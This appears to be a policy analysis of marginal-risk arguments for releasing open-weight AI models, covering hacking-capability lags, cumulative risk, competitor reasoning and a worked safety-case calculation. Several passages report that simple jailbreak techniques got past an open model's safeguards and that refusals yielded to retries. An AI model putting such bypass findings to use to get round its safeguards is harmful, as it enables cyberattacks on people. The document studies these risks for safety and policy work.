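A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a developer's new model scores 62 out of 100 on a hacking test after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer considers a gain of 10 points or more material.

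| Baseline | Score | Gain from the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary tools | 20 | 42 | Material |
| Best existing open model, with the same fine-tuning | 55 | 7 | Not material |
| Leading closed model as sold | 30 | 32 | Material |
| Leading closed model with safeguards off | 80 | None | Not material |
| Rival's open model, due in three months | 64 | None after three months | Not material after that |

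A developer who could pick any row could get any verdict. But attackers will use the best tool they can get, so for a given attacker the gain is

gain = max(0, S_new − S_best)

where S_best is the highest score among the tools that this attacker could use without the release. Someone who cannot defeat a closed model's safeguards would turn to the existing open model, so S_best is 55 and the gain is 7 points. The 32-point gain over the closed model as sold is irrelevant to this person. It would matter if nobody had published the 55-point model, because S_best would then be 30. For someone who can reliably jailbreak the closed model, S_best is 80 and the new model adds nothing.

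Small errors in S_best can change the conclusion. If the developer tested the existing open model only as shipped and it scored 48, the gain would appear to be 14 points, which is material. The scores are also only a proxy for harm. A seven-point gain might mean that attackers can do easy tasks slightly faster, or that they can now complete the one step that used to stop most of them. The developer should therefore report both the difference in scores and which tasks the new model can do that the existing open model cannot.

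### How far open models trail closed ones

Much of the debate about baselines concerns the lag between open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed public measurement of that lag for hacking. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both candidates for the most capable open model when they were released, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well.

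One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, reverse-engineering programs, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

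The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier.

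AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, gave six to ten months. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because there are fewer ranges and a model may get stuck on one because it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders. AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, since V4-Pro refused only occasionally and a few more tries got past the refusals.

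The open models were also cheaper at advertised prices. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

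Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160 on Epoch's index, which combines results from many tests. That is between GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. The leading closed models in October scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

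Epoch AI's figure is longer than AISI's because the two organisations count differently. AISI measures from the closed model's release to the open model's, while Epoch AI measures from the release of closed models with similar scores to the date of its estimate. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so counting from release to release would put it four to five months behind, well within AISI's range. Epoch AI's lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

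Estimates for general ability are somewhat lower. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the gap since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how many days open models took to match earlier frontier scores, and put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

| Source and date | Ability | Lag |
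|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

A developer can't assume that an open model trails closed models by as much in a dangerous skill as it does in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in hacking, so its lag was shorter in hacking. Comparisons of released models also leave out the stronger models that leading laboratories have not released.

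### What a lag says about added risk

The lag between a closed model and an open model with the same ability doesn't measure who can use that ability. An open model that trails by four months gives attackers nothing new if they could already use the closed model freely. But if safeguards kept them out of the closed model, the open release gives them the ability for the first time, and the lag only gave defenders four months' warning.

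Much therefore depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their tests of simple techniques do not show that a skilled jailbreaker would fail against Claude. But the comparison suits attackers with ordinary skills, and it explains how GLM-5.3 can add risk even though it is months behind the most capable models.

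How much a release adds to attackers' abilities also depends on the open models released before and after it. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking. Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones" against 11 for GLM-5.2, and scored 32% against 24% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 followed in August. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers would have waited less than two months for something better. That supports a claim that releasing GLM-5.2 added little, though each new model increased the total ability available to attackers.

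A lag measured in months can also obscure important differences in capability. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in all 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models succeeded in 20 on average. An open model that closes this gap would add far more risk than one that gains the same number of points on easier steps, even if both arrive four months after a closed equivalent. AISI says its measured lag cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

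A model that trails the frontier can still be harmful. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* that GLM 5.3's Firefox attacks could let someone read a victim's files and steal saved passwords after the victim merely loaded a web page. Price also matters, because an attacker may do more damage with the cheaper of two equally able models if they can afford 40 times as many attempts with it. Comparing only the models' scores would put the cheaper model's added risk at zero.

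### What a refusal to release would prevent

The best reason for using marginal risk is that a developer controls only the difference between the harm with a release and the harm without it. If a release would raise yearly harm from 10 units to 10.1, refusing to release prevents only 0.1 units and gives up the benefits of open weights. Paying for patches that cut the total by 5% would prevent about five times as much harm.

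An absolute ceiling on risk gives no guidance once existing models have pushed the risk above it, because every further release then fails, even one that would add no risk. Lowering the total requires measures such as better defences or stronger controls on the next large step in capability. Comparing the risk with and without a given measure or release identifies such measures and the releases worth stopping.

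The method can also count against publication, as it did for non-consensual images, even though Photoshop had existed for decades. It would also do so for a model that far exceeded every open predecessor in a dangerous skill, if closed models with the same skill had safeguards that held. Refusals could then keep the skill from most attackers until another developer published an equivalent model, and the added risk of publishing now would be the estimated harm over that period.

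The strength of the argument depends on how well the developer knows what would be available without the release. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, outsiders can test both and check the claim. If the developer is relying on a rival's announcement, the claim holds only from the day the rival publishes, and the developer loses little by waiting until then. The argument is much weaker if the developer expects an equivalent within a year but cannot name it, because the release would give attackers up to a year of use that withholding the model might have prevented.

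## Objections to marginal-risk reasoning and the replies

A developer that compares its model with what attackers can already download may find that publishing it adds very little risk. Many critics accept the measurement but reject the conclusion, because they worry about what happens when every developer reasons this way. Others doubt that the comparison covers everything an attacker cares about, or think developers wrongly treat a lack of evidence as reassuring.

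### Small increases add up

Small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, even if each release looks acceptable. Suppose that ten releases each raise the yearly risk of some harm by 5% over the level before. Together they raise it by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 = 0.63

or 63%. At one release a month, the risk would double in a little over 14 months. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called this the "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly heating water.

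The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that a developer can get around a limit on the risk added by each release by splitting a large increase into smaller ones. A model that raises risk by 20% would fail a 5% limit, but four successive versions that each add 4.7% would pass. More developers make the problem worse. If ten companies each add 1% a month, total risk grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

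The arithmetic is right if nothing else changes between releases, but defences may improve. The 2025 edition of the safety report notes that a more resilient society could keep the added risk low even as models become more capable. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each of the ten releases, the total would end about 2.5% below where it started. Whether risk is accumulating is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can differ by type of harm. In cybersecurity, the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws suggests that defenders are falling behind.

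Stating added risk as a percentage can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms instead, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A 63% increase means about six more deaths a year if ten were expected at the start, and about 6,300 more if 10,000 were expected.

### Rules that limit the total

A rule can stop total risk from gradually rising only if it refers to something that doesn't change with each release. The table applies four rules to the same ten releases, five a year, each of which would raise the current risk by 5%. The starting risk is 100 units, the limits are invented, and developers withhold any model that fails the rule.

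| Rule | Limit | Releases that pass | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the previous release | 6% more than before | 10 | 163 |
| Fixed reference date | 20% more than at the start | 3 | 116 |
| Cumulative budget | 12 added units a year, for all developers together | 4 | 122 |
| Absolute ceiling | 130 units in total | 5 | 128 |

A **fixed reference date** is the simplest repair. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about saying whether their baseline was a fixed date before modern AI or moved with each new model. The main drawback of a fixed date is that it is unfair to latecomers. In the table, the first three developers use up nearly all the allowable added risk, so the fourth cannot publish a model that adds roughly as much risk as each of theirs. The *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI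 Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers if others carry on with weaker safeguards. The pre-AI baseline also becomes harder to study over time, because fewer people still work without AI.

A **cumulative budget** caps the total risk that all releases may add over a period. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes such a budget within a single AI system, limiting the risk each component contributes. Extending the idea to a whole industry would require someone to divide the budget among developers, and no authority covers both the American and the Chinese ones. Giving it to whoever publishes first would reward haste. A budget does help compare forms of release. The developer of a hosted model can give back its share by restricting access, whereas published weights keep using their share until attackers have moved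 on to something better. A company can also adopt a budget for its own releases without waiting for anyone else, although this does not limit the risk from its rivals.

An **absolute ceiling** on risk is normal in older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Aviation and nuclear engineers can estimate such figures from long records of component failures, while AI developers have little comparable data on catastrophic misuse. The aviation limit also comes from regulators rather than airlines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below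 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify.

Once existing models have exceeded the ceiling on total risk, it would block every later release. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle that could prevent this, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk is acceptable if somebody has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model could pay for software patches that lower total risk by more than the release would raise it, and publish the weights only after users had installed the patches. Somebody would have to check the claimed reduction, and it should concern the same kind of harm, since fewer data thefts do not make up for a pandemic.

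Comparing each new model only with the latest ones is an inadequate release policy, because small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Marginal risk is still useful for choosing between options. A developer can answer much of the objection by reporting both the increase in risk over current models and the increase since a fixed date, and by stating in advance how large the second increase can get before it stops publishing model weights.

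Tse and colleagues tell developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends call for a different release threshold. But their framework can bring back the problem this review is meant to address, because it requires less testing the further a model is below the closed frontier. As the frontier advances, a model that would have needed intensive testing one year needs only light testing the next, although attackers can do just as much with it.

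### When every developer cites another

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by arguing that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this argument relies on "a moving target" and on internal frameworks without outside oversight. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations, and the next developer could cite all three companies' models to make the same argument. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release by its added risk over the previous one.

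Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found comparisons with rival companies in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025. Meta's framework had perhaps the largest loophole, because a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two equally capable models are public, the scenario can occur with either one alone, so neither reaches the threshold, even though withholding both would have prevented the harm.

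A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs* illustrates the gap between marginal and total risk with invented figures about AI takeover. If each developer has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of being unsafe, the risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 percentage points, but those shares add up to less than nine of the 89 points of total risk.

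Each developer is correct that its own model adds little risk, since withdrawing that model alone would leave most of the risk in place. But when several developers could each cause the same harm, their marginal risks do not add up to the total. If every developer considers only the difference its own model makes, nobody takes responsibility for most of the risk.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could say that its precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable anyway. The brief suggests that AI companies could face similar claims, especially if they recognised a risk, introduced safeguards, and then weakened them because a competitor had none.

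### Would a rival publish anyway?

Developers can reply that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's policy allowed the same, but only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. The argument is stronger for open weights than for hosted models in one respect, because a person who can run one downloaded model can usually switch to another easily.

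For misuse, Williams and colleagues say that the reply holds only if attackers know about the rival model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt all three conditions, especially the last, since models with different strengths may be more useful together. The developer must also show that the rival model is equally dangerous, and general benchmarks cannot show that. Özcan and colleagues report that in July 2025 DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored Claude Opus 4 on general ability, although Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as a possible aid to weapons of mass destruction. That score did not show that R1 could give the same help, so it would have been a poor reason for Anthropic to relax its safeguards.

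A rough formula shows how much restraint can achieve. Let *q* be the chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model, *s* the share of attackers who would use it instead, *d* the delay before it appears, and *L* the time for which such a model is useful to attackers. Withholding the model then prevents this share of the harm it would have caused:

1 − q × s × (1 − d/L)

If *q* and *s* are both 90%, the delay is two months, and the model is useful for 24 months, withholding the model prevents 26% of the harm. If *q* is only 50%, withholding it prevents 59%. The share of harm prevented falls to zero only when an equivalent is already available and every attacker would switch to it.

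The formula treats the rival's decision as fixed, but developers react to one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If two companies each publish because they expect the other to, both forecasts come true, and neither company has reduced the other's options by holding back. *marginal risk is bs* makes the same complaint about policy and argues that governments and companies should be agreeing on limits that nobody exceeds.

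Besides publishing or withholding the weights, a developer can also filter its training data, give defenders early access, or publish the results of malicious fine-tuning. Some of these measures remain partly useful even if rival developers do nothing. For example, outsiders can apply a published test to rival models, and defenders can use a few extra weeks of early access to repair some flaws.

The reply therefore holds when independent testers have found an equally dangerous model that anyone can already download. Even then, it supports only the claim that withholding the new model would prevent little harm. It doesn't establish that the total risk is acceptable or excuse the developer from taking easy precautions.

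### What capability scores leave out

Comparing an open model with more capable closed models leaves out attackers who cannot get past the closed models' safeguards. Even an attacker who can jailbreak a closed model may prefer an open one for reasons that test scores do not reflect.

A less capable open model can give an attacker a better chance of success than a closed one if it is cheap enough to run many more times, so comparing only the models' scores can understate the open model's risk. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, a full attempt cost about $85 with a closed Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Suppose an attacker has $1,000, and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time with the closed model and 0.1% of the time with the open one. The attacker can afford 11 attempts with the closed model, for a 10% chance of at least one success, or 840 with the open model,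 for a 57% chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so the open model's real advantage would be smaller.

A model running on an attacker's own machine leaves no records with a provider, which matters to anyone who fears arrest. A tool built around a jailbreak for a hosted model may stop working after the next update, but a criminal can keep using the same downloaded model for years. Attackers can also modify the model to add skills that nobody offers for sale, such as knowledge of one company's industrial equipment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they may also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, because they can study it without anybody watching.

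Supporters of open weights answer that closed models are less safe than this comparison implies. A letter signed by 235 companies in July 2026 argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). That is a fair warning against treating closed models' safeguards as perfect, but imperfect safeguards still stop some attackers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of openness, accepts that restricted access and filters measurably lower several kinds of risk at OpenAI and Anthropic.

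A better reply is that large open models are expensive to run. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert guesses that an open model on the scale of Claude Mythos might need about 100 data-centre chips and cost $10,000 a day. Many people who could download such a model would be unable to run it. But smaller models can also be useful for hacking. Kimi K3 needs only 16 chips, and judging by DeepSeek V4-Pro's price, an attacker might pay a host very little for individual runs.

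This objection succeeds against comparisons with closed models. To repair such a comparison, a developer would have to estimate the money and work a successful attack would take with each model, including the work of getting past safeguards, and the attacker's risk of being caught. The objection is much weaker when both models are open, because users can run either one privately, keep it permanently and modify it. Price and hardware requirements can still differ, so a new open model that matches an old one's scores on a tenth of the hardware adds risk.

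### Who has to supply the missing evidence

Advocates of open release often point out that nobody has shown it to cause much additional harm. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. A simple calculation supports them for rare disasters. If attacks of some kind happened at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years would be

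e^(−λn)

Two years without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 1.5 attacks a year. Ruling out a rate of one attack a century would take about 300 years without one. A clean record is therefore good evidence about frequent harms that people notice, such as crude fraud, but almost no evidence about whether a model makes a pandemic slightly more likely.

AI Frontiers argues that governments should nevertheless permit powerful open models by default. It would allow restrictions only where a model poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce, and only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. It cites the lack of expert consensus on several dangers and warns that precaution would leave businesses and public agencies renting essential technology from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". Developers have already shared more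 than 160,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, which gives some idea of how many people restrictions could affect.

This is a serious case about the downsides of bans, but AI Frontiers also mistakenly multiplies probability and harm by confidence. Suppose a release is equally likely to cause no deaths or 2,000 deaths a year. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Multiplying it by a confidence of 20% would give 200, although the uncertainty doesn't make anyone safer. Publication is also irreversible, which favours caution while the evidence is unclear.

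Lambert's case rests more on the record of past warnings. People called open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and again when GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and the alarm subsided both times. He estimates that open models take 6 to 18 months to catch up, and he considers this delay a good balance between safety and openness. He also argues that if one country stops building the best open models, another will become the centre of the technology. In *6 months to live for open models* (July 2026), Lambert warned that looming policy action could make open models "a permanent second class citizen".

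The false alarms are a good reason to demand specific forecasts, but they concerned much weaker models. Lambert thought hacking was a more tangible danger and accepted that it might prove to be a red line. Evidence since he wrote in April weakens part of his case. Open models are now only four to seven months behind on measures of hacking ability, and GLM 5.3 has turned Firefox patches into working attacks. His warning that a national ban would move development abroad still holds, but it is an argument against bans and doesn't help a developer show that a particular model is safe.

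Much of the dispute about the burden of proof comes from treating a ban and a safety claim alike. A government that wants to forbid publication should have to justify the ban, because it would restrict what other people may do. But if a developer claims that its safeguards are sufficient, the developer should have to support that claim, since it made the claim and can test the weights before anyone else has them. The two camps disagree less about this than their rhetoric suggests. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a legal duty to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document the decision. Özcan and colleagues go further, saying developers should publish only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

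Supporters and critics of marginal-risk reasoning still disagree about what should happen when evaluations are inconclusive. The answer should depend on what people can already download. If a maliciously fine-tuned model does no better at dangerous tasks than older open models fine-tuned the same way, remaining doubts are a weak reason to hold it back. If it clearly beats all of them and nobody can tell how much that would help an attacker, the developer should delay release. Good tests may cost a large share of a small developer's budget, so public institutes would have to run or pay for some of them, or only large companies could afford to prove their case.

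### Weighing misuse against safety research

Some people who worry most about AI takeover argue that publishing a dangerous model could save lives. They concede that publishing a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill many people on average, mainly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. But they say that outside researchers need weights to study how models work and how to control them, and that governments might act if the danger were visible. If this made later, far more powerful systems less likely to take over, the lives saved could outnumber the lives lost.

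In one version of the argument, misuse of the published model causes about 100,000 expected deaths a year, and the expected death toll from advanced AI is perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. If attackers used the model for two years, expected deaths from misuse would total 200,000. Publication would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the expected toll from advanced AI by more than one part in 8,000.

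The argument looks stronger than it is because publication would need to reduce expected deaths from advanced AI by only one part in 8,000 to break even. No experiment could detect such a small effect, or even tell whether it was positive or negative. Open weights may also help people build more powerful systems sooner, which proponents accept would probably be bad. If publication instead increased expected deaths by one part in 8,000, the damage would double. The break-even point also depends on the estimate of the larger risk. If expected deaths from advanced AI were a thousand times lower, publication would have to reduce them by about 12%, which is far harder to believe of any single release.

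The benefits of publishing a model's weights, like the harms, need to be measured against a baseline. Safety researchers have done much of their work on small open models, which run on modest hardware and are usually less dangerous. Larger models may become more useful to them as research software improves, but the case for publishing those models would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access.

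Proponents think the argument supports publication only under certain conditions. They expect developers to filter out virology data, test thoroughly for weapons-related skills and support better screening of DNA orders. They also think the risks of publication would probably outweigh the benefits once models could greatly speed up AI research, and possibly once they could help design new biological weapons. Even with less capable models, a company that published on its own judgment would impose a risk of death on people who had no say.

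A developer that relied on this argument would concede that its safeguards do not keep misuse risk at an acceptable level, and would ask others to tolerate the excess risk for the sake of a larger benefit. A government or another body that answers to the people at risk could decide whether to accept that trade-off, but a company with a commercial interest in the release has a much weaker claim to decide for them.

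## Putting the argument together, with a worked example

A developer that doesn't want to ask the public to accept excess risk usually has to combine several claims, because each safeguard alone leaves too much risk. For example, filtering the training data may weaken a dangerous skill, while a physical control stops some of the attackers who still have it. To find out whether the two together are enough, the developer has to put them into one calculation, detailed enough for an outsider to find a faulty step.

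### From a harm to a list of premises

The developer begins with a single harm, such as an attack of a named kind that kills at least 100 people. It then sets a limit on the risk of that harm over a stated period and says whether the limit applies to total risk or to the risk the release adds. It should do this before testing the model, since test results can influence how much risk seems tolerable.

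Clymer and colleagues arrange their safety case as nested claims. The top claim, that risk stays below the limit, depends on narrower, testable claims. One that is easy to overlook is that the model can contribute to the harm only in the way the developer studied. A developer who has studied only one route to the harm has to explain why the others don't matter or repeat the calculation for each.

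Every premise at the bottom of the argument needs a figure, evidence for the figure, an observation that would refute the premise, and a date for checking it. "The model has strong safeguards" is useless as a premise because no observation would clearly refute it.

### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is a good guide to which premises a safety argument for an open release needs. Tse and colleagues divide the factors that determine risk into four dimensions.

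| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere without telling the developer |
| Threat source | The people, mistakes and model flaws that could set off the harm | Attackers of every tier get access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards, especially skills the attack cannot do without | The level that counts is what a well-resourced attacker can get out of the weights |
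| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the weights too, but may adapt more slowly than attackers |

The danger a release creates depends on the environment, the threat sources and the capability. A release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on its resilience. A model that is too risky to publish this year might therefore be acceptable after defences improve. Defences also differ between countries, and a developer cannot publish weights only in the well-protected ones, so the estimate has to include the places where defences are weakest.

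Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgment instead of a separate test for each dimension. That makes sense because strong defences can compensate for a more capable model. But outsiders cannot easily check an overall judgment that contains no figures, as METR found when it asked OpenAI for the criteria behind its decision on gpt-oss. Even rough figures would let a reviewer see how much the developer relies on each dimension.

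The judgment places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for harm. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take protective measures. The developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access or by hosting the model while it evaluates the weights.
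- **Red:** The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats or cyberattacks. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

A hosted model can stay in the yellow zone indefinitely, protected by identity checks and filters, but an open-weight model loses those protections on the day of publication. Its developer can use the yellow zone to collect evidence, but should publish the weights without restrictions only if that evidence moves the model into the green zone.

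### An invented release

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to publish a model that would help with one kind of attack if someone removed its refusals. Fifty groups attempt the attack each year, and 20% of them (ten groups) have the hardware and skill to run a copy without refusals. A group's chance of success is 0.2% without the model and 0.4% with it. The developer has set a limit of 0.005 added successes a year, or one every 200 years.

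The calculation is

added risk = n × q × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − c) × (1 − f)

where *n* is the number of groups, *q* the share that can run the model, p₀ and p₁ the chances of success without and with it, *c* the share of attempts that a physical control stops, and *f* the share of the uplift that data filtering removes. With no safeguards, the release adds

50 × 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.02

successes a year, or one every 50 years, which is four times the limit.

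The attack requires a material that few companies sell, and their checks on customers stop half of all attempts, whether or not the attacker uses the model. That reduces the added risk to 0.01. The developer has also filtered the training data, which removes 60% of the uplift and leaves 0.004, or one added success every 250 years. Together, the two safeguards bring the release under the limit, although either alone would have left it above.

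This result concerns only the risk added by the release. Even with the suppliers' checks, the fifty groups would achieve 0.05 successes a year without the model, and the release raises that to 0.054. Whether 0.05 is tolerable is a separate question, since that risk would remain if the model were withheld.

The table gives the premises in a form that a reviewer could check.

| Premise | Evidence | What would refute it | Next check |
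|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty groups a year attempt the attack | Police records and expert estimates | A rise in attempts after release | Every six months |
| 20% can run a stripped copy | Testers with realistic budgets try to run one | A host offers a stripped copy, or a small model acquires the same skill | Every month |
| The model raises success from 0.2% to 0.4% | Trials of harmless stand-in tasks, with and without the modified model | A new trial or a better fine-tuning method gives a larger increase | Every six months |
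| Suppliers stop half of all attempts | Disguised orders, placed with the model's help | More than half of the orders get through | Every three months |
| Filtering removes 60% of the uplift | Fine-tuning and document tests on filtered and unfiltered versions | The filtered model keeps more than 40% of the uplift | Every six months, or after a data leak |

A reviewer should also check whether the developer has counted any safeguard twice. The 0.2% and 0.4% in the example are chances of success without supplier checks. If experts had estimated them from past attacks, when the checks were already running, the figures would include the effect of the checks. Halving the risk to account for the checks would then be a mistake, and the correct result would be 0.008, which is over the limit.

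### Changing one premise at a time

The next table changes one premise in each row and, except in the last row, keeps both safeguards.

| Change | Added successes a year | Under 0.005? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | Yes |
| Users supply missing documents, so filtering removes only 30% of the uplift | 0.007 | No |
| A host offers a stripped copy, so all fifty groups can use the model | 0.02 | No |
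| The release inspires one more group a year, which can run the model | 0.0054 | No |
| Existing open models already give a 0.36% chance of success, and the new model has no safeguards | 0.004 | Yes |

The developer may have measured the 60% reduction in uplift by asking the model questions without giving it any reference material. If documents that attackers supply restore half of what filtering removed, the reduction falls to 30%. The case then fails, because filtering has to remove at least 50% of the uplift for the release to pass. The developer should therefore test the filtered model with the best documents an attacker could plausibly find, and use that result in the calculation.

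The case still holds if access grows somewhat, but it fails once more than 25% of the groups can use the model. The 20% premise could become false in a day if a single company sold access to a hosted copy with the safeguards removed.

For the ten groups that would have tried anyway, the model adds only 0.004 successes in total, because it raises a chance of success they already had. If a group would not have tried without the model, its whole chance of success counts as added risk. With both safeguards in place, that is 0.28% × 0.5, or 0.0014 a year. One such group adds about a third as much risk as the ten existing groups combined, which is enough to put the release over the limit. A developer that assumes the number of attempts will stay at fifty has to justify that assumption.

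If attackers can already reach 0.36% with other open models, the new one raises their chance of success by only 0.04 percentage points. Ten groups then add 0.004 successes a year, and the release passes without any safeguards. The developer can claim that the release adds little risk, but not that its safeguards are sufficient, since they contributed nothing to the result. The claim of little added risk also depends on the same ten groups being able to use the existing models. Five similar releases in a row would add 0.02 successes a year, so a developer making this claim also needs a cumulative budget.

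Filtering would still be worthwhile in this case. The filtered model would give attackers a 0.28% chance of success, less than the 0.36% they could get elsewhere. They would have no reason to switch, so the added risk would fall to roughly zero unless combining the two models worked better.

### Layers that fail together

People who manage risk often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* explains that each slice has holes, but the next slice may stop a threat that gets through the first. The worked example multiplies the two safeguards' effects, which is correct only if the holes don't line up. They often will, because a group that is good at finding missing documents is probably also good at deceiving suppliers.

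Suppose that five of the ten groups are skilled and five are not. The suppliers stop 20% of the skilled groups' attempts and 80% of the others', and filtering removes 30% of the uplift for the skilled groups and 90% for the others. The averages are still 50% and 60%, but the added risk is now

5 × 0.002 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0058

and the release fails. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the skilled groups, whom both safeguards hardly affect. Improving either safeguard against unskilled groups would raise its average score and leave the danger almost unchanged.

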